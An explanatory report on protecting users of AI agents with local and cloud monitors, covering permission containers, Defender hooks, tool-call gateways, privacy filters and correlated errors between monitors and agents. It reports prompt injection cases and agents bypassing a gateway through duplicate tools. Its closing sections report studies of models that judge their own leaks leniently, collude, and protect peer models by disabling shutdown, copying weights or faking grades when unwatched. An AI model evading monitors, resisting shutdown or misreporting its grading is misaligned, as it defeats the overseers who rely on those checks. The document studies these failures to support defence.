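MXC became generally available in October. Microsoft's announcement, reposted as *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of an agent that updates a website. The agent may change the site's code and read the live server's settings, but it may not change those settings. If it decides that changing them is the fastest way to finish, Windows should block the change, however reasonable the agent's explanation. The agent has no control over the list of permissions.

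The containers also work for a cloud agent whose commands run on the PC. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that stays in the user's session while its commands run inside containers. Windows 365 for Agents moves the work off the PC, which protects the user's machine but leaves a local monitor with no actions to check.

The protection depends on the quality of the list, which developers and companies' IT departments write. In October, Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft's AI-Powered Windows Strategy* that Microsoft would "soon" let IT departments manage the containers through Intune, its device-management service. Home users will probably depend on the limits the agent's developer has chosen.

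### What Defender inspects

A planted instruction can still misdirect an agent within its permitted limits. Microsoft addresses this with Defender, the security software in Windows. According to Microsoft, Defender inspects the user's prompt, each tool call before it runs, and each tool response. It does so through hooks, points where an agent such as Claude Code lets outside software examine and stop an action.

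For example, if a documentation page contains a hidden instruction to send a password file to a web address, Defender should detect the instruction in the tool's response and block the agent before any data leaves the PC.

Defender checks for prompt injection at all three points. MobileGrail also compares the agent's actions with the user's request, but Microsoft doesn't describe Defender doing this. Defender might well allow an overeager agent to delete the wrong folder if no planted text was involved.

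It is unclear from Microsoft's documents whether Defender makes its judgment on the device. Microsoft writes that Defender blocks unsafe actions "at the local endpoint level", but that describes where the block takes effect. *Stopping Prompt Injection at the Endpoint*, a practitioner's account, examines the hook settings on a PC with GitHub's Copilot CLI. Each hook starts a Defender program on the PC and gives it 12 seconds to finish. That program could judge the text itself or send it to a server, and the test triggered no detections that might have shown which. Microsoft's setup instructions require a minimum version of Defender's detection files on the device, which suggests that at least some of the scanning is local.

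Defender's check starts on the device, but it isn't yet evidence that a small local model can monitor a cloud agent. The company publishes no miss rate or false-positive rate for it, and calls the added latency "minimal" without giving a figure. Microsoft recommends that companies first use an audit mode, which records detections without blocking anything, and review the alerts for one to two weeks.

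Microsoft announced in June that Defender's protections against prompt injection were available to all Windows customers, including consumers. But according to its setup instructions, the hook-based protection requires test versions of Defender's updates and Defender for Endpoint, a product for organisations. Microsoft may have been referring to some other protection, so home users may not have this one.

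Coverage also depends on the agent. At launch, *The next frontier in endpoint security* (Shteinberg, 2026) listed only Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI as supported. A later practitioner's guide, *Configure AI agent runtime protection preview with Microsoft Defender for Endpoint*, still describes the feature as a preview but adds four more apps and extensions. For some agents without hooks, including ChatGPT Desktop, Defender can instead inspect the traffic between the agent and its cloud model. That method doesn't cover agents that accept only a particular security certificate.

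### Android's limits on Gemini

Google's *Android’s Agentic Future* describes limits on Gemini when it operates apps on a phone. Gemini starts a task only when the user asks, and it can access only the apps the user allows. Google designed it to ask for confirmation before making a purchase. The user can watch it work, and if they switch to something else, a notification they can't dismiss stays on the screen.

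Google also promised a setting that turns automation on for individual apps, and a history of which assistants were active in the last 24 hours and which apps they used.

To pay Daniel, Gemini would need access to WhatsApp and the payment app. The user could keep it out of everything else, including a separate banking app. But permission to use the payment app doesn't limit who receives the money. A confirmation would give the user a chance to notice the wrong number, but Google doesn't specify whether sending money to a friend counts as a purchase. The user could also notice the mistake in the live view, but only if they were watching.

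Google wrote that it was building prompt injection safeguards into Android, similar to those in Chrome's auto browse. Chrome has several, including the User Alignment Critic and the page classifier, but Google didn't say which Android would get or whether they would run on the phone.

### A folder and a payment

Suppose a user lets an agent handle their bills but forbids it to open a folder of medical records. If Windows enforces the rule correctly, the agent can't open the folder, no matter what it has read or misunderstood. The rule doesn't depend on why the agent tries to open it, so nobody has to measure a miss rate for different kinds of prompt injection.

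Payments are harder to handle with a rule. The wanted payment to Daniel and the unwanted one use the same app, button and amount, so a rule about payments would block both or allow both. To tell them apart, a monitor has to classify each payment by whether it goes to the Daniel the user meant.

More detailed rules can narrow this gap with very little overhead. *aiAuthZ* (Kodathala, 2026) describes a gateway that checks each tool call before it runs. It first checks whether the user may use the tool. It then compares details such as the file path, web address or recipient with lists of what the policy allows or forbids, and finally checks that the agent hasn't used the tool too often.

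The gateway took between 0.006 and 0.030 milliseconds to make each decision. MobileGrail's average check takes 5.07 seconds, about 170,000 times as long as the slowest of these decisions. The gateway's times exclude the time needed to reach the separate server it runs on, but a phone could apply the same kind of rule without a network connection. A device could easily check every action this way and run its guard model only on actions the rules can't decide.

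Kodathala tested the gateway on the banking tasks in AgentDojo with two models, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The gateway relied mainly on a list of known payees. It blocked all seven calls that served the attacker, including payments and two password changes. But it also blocked a legitimate payment to a new payee, which reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 100% to 80% for each model.

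No attack succeeded against either model even without the gateway, so the gateway's only measurable effect on the final results was the lost work. The test was small, with 20 combinations of task and attack for each model and defence.

In a separate test of 15 models on eight attacks, the gateway reduced the worst-case attack success rate to zero for every model. On their own, the models that completed the test had refused between 38% and 100% of the attacks. The zero is expected, since the policy forbade the tools the attacks needed, as Kodathala acknowledges. It is still useful because the protection doesn't depend on the model, so a user could switch to a less cautious agent without losing it.

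The payee list would block the first payment to Daniel even though the user wants it. If both Daniels were already on the list, it would let the agent pay the wrong one. Fixed rules and a guard model would work best together. The rules could pick out new payees, and the guard could compare the number with the one in WhatsApp.

Kodathala concedes that permitted calls can still combine into something harmful, because the rules judge each one separately.

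### Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach

A coding agent with the user's access to a PC may be able to change a monitor's settings, stop its program or overwrite its files. An overeager agent might do this even without a hidden goal, just to finish the user's task when the monitor keeps blocking it.

An agent can also bypass a monitor without tampering with it. Kodathala connected the gateway to two agent programs and left the programs' built-in tools for commands, files and web access switched on. The model used those tools for the sensitive action, so the gateway never received the request. Defender's hooks are similarly limited because they work only where the agent's developer has provided them.

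Kodathala suggests three remedies:

- Software can check the agent's configuration for tools that duplicate the gateway's.
- The agent can run on a network whose only exit is the gateway.
- The gateway can hold the passwords and add them only to requests it has approved.

The last is the strongest, because an agent that gets around the gateway still has no password to use. A local monitor could protect payments the same way if the agent never held the credential that releases the money.

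Kodathala puts the gateway on another machine, where the agent has no access. A local monitor can't be on another machine, so it needs boundaries within the device, such as separate accounts. If the monitor runs under an account that the agent can't control, access control lists can stop the agent from changing the monitor's files. Running the agent in a separate session also keeps it from clicking "Approve" on the user's own desktop.

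These boundaries fail if the agent has administrator rights. For Copilot Actions, Microsoft gives the agent a standard account, which lacks those rights. Defender's tamper protection also prevents unauthorized changes to its settings for checking agents. On Android, keeping Gemini out of the Settings app and the monitor's own app should provide some of the same protection.

A more capable agent might break out of its container. Microsoft mentions research showing that language models are getting better at escaping sandboxes, and it plans the micro-VMs partly for this reason.

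Signed updates protect the monitor's files when a new version arrives. The developer signs each version with a secret key, and the device uses the matching public key to verify that the file came from the developer and hasn't been changed. Microsoft requires agents that integrate with Windows to be signed, partly so that it can revoke bad ones. A monitor needs at least as much protection, so the device should verify both the program and the model file, check them again when they load, and block a return to older versions with known faults.

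### Hardware isolation

Accounts and signature checks rely on the operating system, so anything that takes control of the system can change the monitor too. *AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) uses a feature of newer Arm processor designs to protect software even in that case. The agent program, its language model and outside apps each run in a separate virtual machine, whose memory the main operating system can't read or change.

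Before a company sends its model to the device, the processor's trusted software provides a signed statement of what is running in the virtual machine. The company sends the model only if the statement matches what it expects. The software that enforces the separation has fewer places for a serious flaw because it has only about 27,000 lines of code, compared with about 300,000 in the hypervisor that would otherwise have to be trustworthy.

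The protection added less than 5.15% to the total time per query, compared with running the parts as ordinary programs. But no commercial device had the required hardware, so Abdollahi and colleagues used a prototype on a small development board, where a chatbot with about one billion parameters took 278 seconds to answer without the protection and 290 with it. The small slowdown is encouraging, but these times don't show how fast a protected monitor would be on a phone. The prototype also couldn't yet give the virtual machines secure access to graphics or AI processors, which a monitor might need to run at a tolerable speed.

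*AgenTEE* protects an agent, and nobody has reported using it to protect a monitor. A guard model could run in its own virtual machine, but it would still get its screenshots from the main operating system and rely on that system to enforce its verdicts. An attacker who controlled the system could give the guard false screenshots or make the phone ignore a block. Abdollahi and colleagues assume that users can trust this part of their device. To protect a payment fully, the hardware would also have to secure the path from the screen to the guard and from the guard to the payment.

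### Copied and altered model files

Every phone that runs a local monitor holds a copy of its model. In *SoK*, a survey of security for AI on phones, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) consider attacks on model files more practical than many others because attackers can study a model on a device they own.

Copying a monitor threatens its users as well as the developer's investment. An attacker with a copy can test harmful actions in private until the monitor allows one, then use that action against everyone who has the same version. A monitor on a server doesn't expose its files this way, and its operator may notice repeated testing. Google's move of Chrome's scam detection to its servers would have these side benefits.

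To alter the model on someone else's phone, an attacker generally needs access to that phone or a way to deliver a false update. The result could be worse, because an altered model may behave normally except in the cases the attacker has chosen. The user would still see it block other dangerous actions and have no reason to suspect it.

Huang and colleagues describe four kinds of defence. Obfuscation disguises the model's structure and contents, authorization restricts who can use it, and hardware isolation protects it while it runs. Watermarking helps a developer prove that a copied model is theirs, but it doesn't protect a user whose monitor an attacker has already learned to fool. Huang and colleagues conclude that existing defences give only partial protection and often slow the model down or are hard to deploy. Researchers have found weaknesses in one early obfuscation tool.

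Signatures and isolation protect a person relying on a monitor better than secrecy does, because they make the monitor harder to alter even when its model is public. Anyone can already download Prompt Guard 2 and BrowseSafe, so developers who use them have to assume that attackers have practised on the same models.

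## Local filters that limit what the cloud agent sees

Protecting a local monitor from tampering doesn't reduce how much private data the cloud agent receives. For example, MobileGrail checks every screen on the phone, but a cloud agent would still need those screens to do its work.

Suppose a user asks a cloud agent to pay Daniel back $30 through a banking app. The agent needs a screenshot to find the payment button, but the screenshot also shows the user's balance, salary and a recent payment to a clinic. If a second company checked the payment on its own servers, it would learn about the clinic too. A monitor on the phone prevents that, but the agent's provider already has the screenshot. If the provider would otherwise run the check itself, as Anthropic does for Claude Code, moving the check to the phone adds almost no privacy.

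The privacy advantage is clearer when a local monitor uses information that the agent never receives. The phone might hold old bank statements showing that the user has always paid Daniel at an account ending in 6204. If the agent enters a different account, the monitor can block the payment without sending the statements to anyone. A correction that specifies the account ending in 6204 would still disclose part of the number, so a warning that the account looks wrong would reveal less. A hijacked agent could also try one account after another and learn from which ones are blocked, which is another reason to stop an agent after repeated blocks.

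To keep the clinic payment from the provider, local software has to change or withhold data before the agent receives it.

### Rewriting the user's questions

The simplest filters work on what the user types. *Guarding Your Conversations* (Uzor, Al-Qudah and colleagues, 2025) describes an "LLM gatekeeper", a small model on the user's computer that rewrites each question to remove personal details before the software sends it to GPT-4o. Many earlier filters replaced the details with placeholders, but the gatekeeper rephrases the sentence. "My son Leo at Hill School has had a rash for three days" might become "A child has had a rash for three days".

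The researchers tested two gatekeepers, Microsoft's Phi3.5 (2.2 GB) and Google's Gemma2 (5.4 GB), on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. They first used 120 real health questions, to which they had added personal details by hand. The filter added a few seconds to each answer. Gemma2 preserved the meaning of the questions better than Phi3.5, according to a standard measure of text similarity.

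Next, 39 students and staff each asked six health questions containing made-up private information. Most agreed that the gatekeeper had removed the information and kept the meaning of their questions, and that the wait was acceptable.

But Uzor and colleagues didn't count how many details got through. They write that they had no suitable objective measure of privacy, so the only evidence on leakage is the participants' impressions. People can easily overlook a combination of details that identifies them, such as a rare illness and a small town. In a study of clinical letters that the researchers cite, a local model missed 1.95% of the sensitive information, but it had 70 billion parameters, far too many for a phone.

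The study also doesn't measure any loss in task success, because GPT-4o only answered questions. A filter on the user's typing wouldn't hide the clinic payment from an agent paying Daniel, because the agent would read it from the screen.

### SlotGuard: substitutes that still work

Coding agents also pick up much of their private data from what they read. After each command, the agent's software adds the output to a transcript and sends it to the provider. *SlotGuard* (Xia and Park, 2026) describes a case from a set of session logs where a command that listed running programs also printed an access key, which then stayed in the transcript.

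SlotGuard runs on the user's computer and rewrites the transcript before it leaves. It uses fixed rules to find file paths, email addresses, passwords and similar items. In a path such as "/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf", it replaces the user's folders and the file's name with labelled placeholders but keeps "legal" and ".pdf". This hides that the file concerns Bob's layoff but still shows that it is a PDF in a legal folder. SlotGuard replaces passwords and keys with fake ones in the same format, so commands containing them still look valid.

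A table on the computer links each substitute to the original. When the model issues a command, SlotGuard checks the substitutes against the table and restores the real values just before the command runs.

In synthetic coding sessions, SlotGuard removed all 20,814 characters that the researchers had marked as sensitive in or around file paths. None of 852 planted credentials leaked either, while a simpler placeholder system leaked 23.5% of them because it missed credentials that appeared in pieces. The researchers then compared task success on 200 short tasks:

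| Cloud model | No filter | Generic labels | SlotGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 100% | 2.5% | 89.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 2.5% | 98.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 2.5% | 100% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 93.5% | 2.5% | 93.5% |

Replacing data with generic labels such as "PATH" hides it but makes the agent almost useless, because the agent can no longer write commands that work. Replacements that keep the data's original format avoid most of this loss.

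The zero leakage is less certain to hold in real use, because the test data contained planted secrets of known kinds. In a separate set of 24 difficult inputs, SlotGuard missed one, the path to an administrator's private login key. Xia and Park also didn't test whether an attacker could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text.

SlotGuard relies mostly on rules, which take about 14 microseconds per step. An optional small model takes about 0.7 seconds, but it can recognize sensitive names that no rule describes. In a test on 30 filenames, adding the model raised the share of sensitive filenames found from 40% to 100%.

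Xia and Park acknowledge that SlotGuard can't stop a planted instruction from making the agent send data out. The local software might even put the real key into the harmful command, so something still has to check the action.

### PlanTwin: planning from an abstract copy

SlotGuard still sends most of the text to the provider. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PLANTWIN*, describe a system that sends none of the user's files, only a coarse description of them. Local software prepares the description in four stages:

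1. It identifies what each item is and what the agent could use it for.
2. It removes names, addresses, passwords and other identifying details.
3. It replaces exact values with broad categories, such as "recent" for a date or "medium" for a size.
4. It puts the result into a fixed form with no room for free text.

The cloud model might see a bank statement as "artifact 17", a restricted document that is recent and contains tables and dates. It also gets a list of permitted operations, such as comparing two documents, and uses them to write a plan. A local gatekeeper checks each step against fixed rules, carries it out on the real files and returns a similarly reduced result. The gatekeeper can ask the user to approve risky steps.

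Many harmless-looking facts can together identify a file, so each fact is worth a number of points. An item's type is worth 0.5 points, its role 2, and each link to another item 3. Revealing an item's type, role, and one link therefore adds 5.5 points to its total. The gatekeeper keeps a running total for every item and refuses any request that would push the total over a limit.

The researchers tested PlanTwin on 60 synthetic tasks. They scored plans with F1, comparing the operations in each approved plan with those the task required.

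| Cloud planner | Full data | Personal details redacted | PlanTwin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.843 | 0.887 | 0.808 |
| GLM 5 | 0.834 | 0.855 | 0.810 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.802 | 0.788 | 0.792 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.832 | 0.861 | 0.689 |

PlanTwin let no sensitive items reach the cloud, while ordinary redaction let 16.5% through. The best small model scored 0.567 when planning alone, so the cloud planner still contributed a lot.

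The paper's abstract gives a loss of less than 2.2%, but that figure comes from switching off individual privacy stages within PlanTwin. Scores were 1% to 17% lower than with full data, depending on the planner. The scores are for plans, so they don't show how many tasks the agent would have completed.

The descriptions can still reveal which files they describe. In one experiment with no limit on disclosure, an attacker who saw every field and already knew 15 candidate files matched a description to the right one 94.1% of the time. This shows why PlanTwin needs disclosure limits, but the experiment didn't test how well they work. Strict limits also make plans worse, since cutting them to a quarter of their normal size lowered the plan score to 0.513.

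Preparing the description took 13 to 34 seconds on average with a two-billion-parameter local model, and less than a millisecond with rules alone. PlanTwin seems better suited to files than to phone screens. Before it could handle a payment to Daniel, a developer would have to turn the banking app's buttons into operations such as "pay a saved contact".

### Sending a program to the data

*Should SLMs Be in the Driver's Seat?*, an October 2026 study by Radovič, Canini and Pejović (2026), goes further and moves the whole task onto the device. The cloud model writes a program, and a small local model reads the private data:

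1. The device sends the user's request to the cloud model, which chooses the app functions it needs.
2. The cloud model writes a program and sends it to the device.
3. The device runs the program. When the program needs to understand private text, it asks the local model a single question and requires an answer in a set form, such as a number.
4. If the program fails, the device sends back the error message and the cloud model tries again, up to five attempts in all.

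In one test task, a user wants to repay Kristin for groceries, but the amount appears only in their text messages. The program takes 17 steps, and 16 of them are ordinary code. The other step uses the local model to find the amount, so the conversation never leaves the device.

The researchers used AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in simulated apps. They ran all the models, including the local one with nine billion parameters, on data-centre processors. The table shows the share of tasks completed, with results on a harder set in brackets.

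| Cloud model | Cloud agent reads the data | Program alone | Program with local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-coder-next | 59.5% (29.5%) | 33.3% (13.4%) | 38.7% (15.6%) |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 57.1% (38.6%) | 42.3% (25.7%) | 52.4% (28.8%) |
| Qwen 3.6 27B | 81.0% (59.2%) | 45.8% (36.2%) | 60.7% (41.5%) |

The local model helped in every case, but a cloud agent that could read everything always did better. With the strongest cloud model, keeping the data local lowered performance by about 20 percentage points on the ordinary tasks.

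The local model doesn't need to be large. A two-billion-parameter version, paired with the same cloud model, completed 61.3% of the ordinary tasks, about as many as the larger version. But when models with fewer than five billion parameters ran the whole task themselves, none completed more than 5.9%. Small models seem much more dependable when given one narrow question at a time, which is encouraging for monitors that only check whether two account numbers match.

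Some information still reaches the provider. On the harder tasks, 12 of 2,917 error messages (0.4%) contained messages, notes or file contents. Others revealed less, such as that a certain file didn't exist. Radovič and colleagues want the local model to clean error messages in future. They also assume that the request contains nothing private, although the request about Kristin reveals who paid for the user's groceries.

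Hiding the data makes errors harder to fix. When the local model couldn't find the requested information, the cloud model's next program failed in the same way 55.6% of the time.

This design offers some protection against prompt injection, because the cloud model doesn't read Kristin's messages. A planted message could still make the local model return the wrong amount. A program may also fail after sending the payment, so running it again could pay Kristin twice. A local monitor would still be useful for checking the amount and whether the payment had already gone through.

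### A larger monitor in a protected cloud

An alternative is to send the data to a large monitor on servers designed to keep even their operator from reading it. A larger monitor could catch much more, as MobileGrail's cloud teacher did in the tests on stored tasks.

Google's Private AI Compute, launched in November 2025, could run such a monitor. Yagnik (2025), in *Private AI Compute*, promises that no one but the user can access the data, "not even Google". Google first used the system for suggestions and recording summaries on Pixel phones, and it hasn't announced an agent monitor that runs there.

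The phone encrypts its data so that only approved servers can read it. Hardware isolates those servers' memory, much as *AgenTEE* does on a device, and provides signed evidence of what software they are running. According to Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025), staff can't access user data even in an emergency, and the system discards the data when the session ends.

Google hired the security firm NCC Group to examine the system. In their audit report, also titled *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that it gives users strong protection against a rogue employee. But Google as an organization could still expose the data if it chose to, because it runs the central system used to verify which servers are genuine and designs the chips that process the unencrypted data. The auditors consider some trust in the chips' maker unavoidable,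 because methods for computing on encrypted data are far too slow for modern AI.

The auditors also found that the timing of requests could identify a user under certain conditions. They rated this hard to exploit, and Google responded that traffic from many users makes it even harder. The audit didn't cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that isolates some of the servers.

*Google plans to give Private AI Compute a memory that follows users* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google has since published a tamper-proof record of its server software, so that phones can verify the software before sending data. Google also plans to add long-term storage, with the keys held only on users' devices. A monitor could use this storage to remember a user's rules across a phone and a laptop. It wouldn't need the storage for a single task, because the phone could send an authorization record with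 every check.

*Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes how Apple runs its AI features on Google's servers while allowing only software that Apple has approved. Apple promises to publish all this software for inspection. For parts that could leak data if an attacker compromised them, it requires evidence from at least two independent hardware suppliers. This should make it harder for Google or a chip maker alone to change the system unnoticed, but users still have to trust Apple.

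Even with a protected monitor, an ordinary cloud agent still receives the screenshot of the banking screen. Running the agent itself in the protected cloud would help more. Apple's system is meant for this, including tasks in which the model uses tools.

### Whom the user has to trust

| Arrangement | What the agent's provider receives | What the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Local monitor with an ordinary cloud agent | Every screen the agent reads | The provider and the monitor's developer |
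| LLM gatekeeper or SlotGuard | Text without the details the filter found | The filter to find them, and the provider with the rest |
| PlanTwin | Coarse descriptions of files | The local software and its disclosure limits |
| Cloud-written program | The request and any error messages | The local software and the program itself |
| Monitor in a protected cloud | Every screen the agent reads | The provider and the company that runs the protected cloud |

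The cloud-written program runs on the device that holds the private data, so a faulty or malicious program could read Kristin's messages and upload them. The device should use fixed rules to limit which apps and network addresses the program can reach, and a local monitor could inspect the code before it runs.

All the local options also depend on the developer of the local software. If that developer is the agent's provider, the user still relies on one company, though outside researchers can examine what the software sends from their own devices.

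### When a monitor becomes surveillance

A monitor that checks every screen may read private messages, medical results and bank balances. It could become a surveillance tool even if the model never leaves the phone. An employer could have it report staff who look for other jobs, or a government could make its developer add a rule about political material. Whether the monitor protects its user or is used to spy on them depends on what it stores, what it reports and who controls its rules.

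A monitor needs some memory. To check the payment to Daniel, it has to store the recipient and the amount, but it can delete both when the task ends. It needs old screenshots for only a few steps, and it doesn't need to read the screen when no agent is working. A log of blocked actions could record "recipient didn't match" without keeping the screenshot of the bank account. PlanTwin keeps its disclosure log on the user's side.

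Deciding what a monitor should report is harder, because developers need examples of its mistakes to improve it. For Private AI Compute, Google blocks user data by default from leaving through logs and crash reports, and says it receives only anonymous statistics. A local monitor could do the same, but a developer could then learn that it blocks 2% of payments without learning which blocks were wrong. The developer could ask the user to report a particular case, after showing them exactly what the report contains.

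Users also need a way to check these promises. Pixel phones list each request to Private AI Compute in a network log, so users can at least see when data leaves. For a local monitor that doesn't need a cloud model, the operating system could go further and block all network access, leaving a separate program to deliver updates.

An update can change the arrangement, as happened when Chrome's scam detection began sending page text to Google. A signature proves who issued an update, but not that the new version collects no more data than the old one. The user should be able to see such a change and refuse it.

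Who controls a monitor's rules matters even when nothing leaves the device, because the monitor can block lawful actions that its developer dislikes. Anderson and colleagues describe a filter in Private AI Compute that checks the model's responses against Google's policies. If a monitor ran there under the same design, that filter would check its verdicts too.

On a personal phone, the user should be able to read the rules and change most of them, with a confirmation step that the agent can't complete. On a work computer, an employer has good reason to stop an agent from sending customer records to a stranger, but alerts about the agent's actions can also reveal what an employee was reading or writing. The employer could set the rules for company data and receive alerts only about that data, while anything from the employee's personal accounts stays on the device.

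## When monitor and agent fail together: shared errors, collusion and evasion

Even a monitor that its user fully controls adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. The agent already refuses many harmful requests and ignores many planted instructions. A dangerous action gets through when both the agent and the monitor fail to recognise the danger.

### How often two checks both miss

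Suppose the agent misses a share *a* of dangerous cases, the monitor misses a share *b*, and *r* is the correlation between their misses. If *r* is 0, the misses are independent. If it is positive, the two tend to miss the same cases. The share that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) uses this formula for two models that judge the same claims. The first part is the overlap expected by chance, and the second is the extra overlap from correlated errors. If each check misses 10% of the dangerous cases, the share missed by both is 1% when their errors are independent and 5.5% when *r* is 0.5.

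In the second case, the monitor lets through 55% of the cases that the agent got wrong, although its overall miss rate is 10%. The effect can be large even when the correlation is small. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent misses 2% of dangerous cases and a guard misses 20%. With a correlation of 0.1, the guard would let through 48% of the agent's mistakes. A guard can therefore perform much worse on a strong agent's mistakes than its miss rate on a general benchmark suggests.

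A second monitor adds little if it misses most dangerous commands, even when its errors have a low correlation with the first monitor's. In Anthropic's comparison of hired testers with Claude Code's classifier, 110 dangerous commands got past both, and about 100 would be expected if their errors were independent. This implies a correlation of about 0.09, so the errors were nearly independent. The testers still added almost nothing, because they missed 86% of the dangerous commands.

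### How similar models' mistakes are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice questions that both got wrong. On a leaderboard with 71 models and 14,042 questions, they did so 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the three wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with about 13% by chance.

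Models agreed more on their mistakes if they came from the same company, shared an architecture or were of similar size. More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes, even across companies and architectures. Using models from different companies therefore does not guarantee different errors. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions they both got wrong, although no public information links the two.

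The 60% figure can't be used for *r* because it covers only questions that both models got wrong. When two monitors that can only allow or block both miss a case, they always make the same mistake, so the relevant measure is how often they miss the same case.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measure similarity in a way that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong in 82% of cases by chance, so high agreement doesn't by itself show that their errors are related. A simple correction is

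(observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

In the earlier example with 10% miss rates and a correlation of 0.5, the two checks are both right or both wrong in 91% of cases, and the formula gives (0.91 − 0.82) / 0.18 = 0.5. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, works the same way but also uses the probability each model assigns to each answer and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

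Researchers sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. In a separate test, nine models judged the answers of 39 models without an answer key and gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged 71% of the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was more accurate. The bias remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy and tended to be stronger in smaller judges.

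These findings suggest that a small local monitor's errors may overlap less with those of a strong cloud agent, because the two differ so much in size and accuracy, but the monitor also makes more errors. As an invented example, suppose the agent misses 10% of dangerous cases. If a small monitor misses 30% and its errors have a correlation of 0.1 with the agent's, 4.4% of dangerous cases get past both. If a larger monitor misses 10% and the correlation is 0.4, 4.6% get past both. A weaker monitor could therefore, in principle, be just as useful.

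Kim and colleagues also found that judges underrated models more accurate than themselves, because the judges marked correct answers wrong when their own answers would have differed. A small guard could wrongly block a stronger agent's actions for the same reason. But both studies used mostly multiple-choice questions, and neither measured how a guard's errors on proposed actions overlap with an agent's.

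### Different model families and different evidence

Gorbett and colleagues tested whether pairing models from different families reduces shared misses. They had pairs of open models, ranging from 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, judge the same true and false claims. In the main comparison, they used probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity instead of its written answer.

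Pairing probes across model families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both probes accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type of probe, the correlation also fell, but that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so a developer would learn much more from testing a particular pair than from checking who made each model. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) also found no statistically significant difference between same-family and cross-family pairs after accounting for capability.

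It seems to matter more whether the monitors read the same evidence. In *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, Zanolini (2026) had twelve small open models from four families decide whether a payment should go ahead, each checking it against one of three sources. For a company, these might be the supplier's invoice, the company's own record of the supplier and the supplier's website. Every attack that reliably got a monitor to approve a fraudulent payment worked through one source and fooled only monitors that read that source.

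This suggests counting sources instead of votes. A rule that required approval from monitors reading at least two different sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments. The best rule based on the number of approvals was equally safe but blocked 7.4%.

The monitors were less robust against attempts to make them refuse correct payments. They all read the agent's note explaining the payment, and false warnings in it misled small models from every family. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra ignored the warnings, and Gemini 4 Argon ignored them in all but one case. When Zanolini hid the note from the small monitors, wrongful refusals fell almost to their normal level. This supports Anthropic's decision to remove the agent's prose from its classifier's input.

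After one false warning, only monitors of a single source still approved a correct payment. As a result, no rule based on the twelve models alone could have stopped every fraud and allowed every correct payment under all the attacks Zanolini measured. Adding a fixed program that compares the payment's details with the records made such a rule possible again.

In the payment to Daniel, the agent and MobileGrail both read the WhatsApp chat. If a message there gives a false new number, both systems may accept it, even if different companies made them. An old bank statement on the phone would provide a second source for the number.

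### Going easy on one's own work

A monitor can share an agent's errors without favouring the agent, but some models do judge their own work more leniently. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the same actions under two conditions. In one, the action appeared earlier in the conversation as the model's own. In the other, it appeared in a new conversation as material from the user.

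The models often rated an action as safer or more correct when it appeared to be their own. In one coding test, they were five times as likely to approve a code change that followed a planted instruction if the change appeared to be theirs. Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of some leaks of confidential documents as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when it had just leaked the documents itself. More reasoning didn't consistently reduce the bias.

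Telling a model that it had produced an action did little to bias its judgment of that action. The bias came mainly from where the action appeared in the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had actually produced the action. A developer who tests a monitor on stored examples from other models could therefore overestimate how well the monitor will check its own work.

Starting a new conversation for each check avoids much of the problem. Claude Code's classifier reviews the user's messages and the agent's actions in a separate check, so using a Claude model to check a Claude agent doesn't by itself create this bias. A separate guard on a phone should largely avoid it too, though it can still miss the same problems as the agent.

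Khullar and colleagues distinguish this bias from collusion, in which a monitor recognises a harmful action and approves it anyway to help the agent. The result for the user may be the same, but collusion is harder to detect because a colluding monitor could behave well in tests and approve harmful actions only in real use.

### Models that protect other models

Some models have acted to protect another AI without being told to. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* tested eight models, including GPT 5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave each model a task and information about its past interactions with another model. All eight sometimes protected the other model from shutdown, for example by introducing errors into their answers, disabling the shutdown process or copying the other model's weights elsewhere. In some settings they did so up to 99% of the time.

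Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) reports a case that closely resembles monitoring, in which models grading other models sometimes pretended to grade accurately when they thought humans were watching, then changed the scores when they thought nobody was.

These behaviours may come from a reluctance to give scores that would harm someone the grader has a history with, rather than from any special loyalty among AI models. *Peer Preservation in LLMs*, a replication, replaced the other model with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the graders were no more protective of the AI than of the human.

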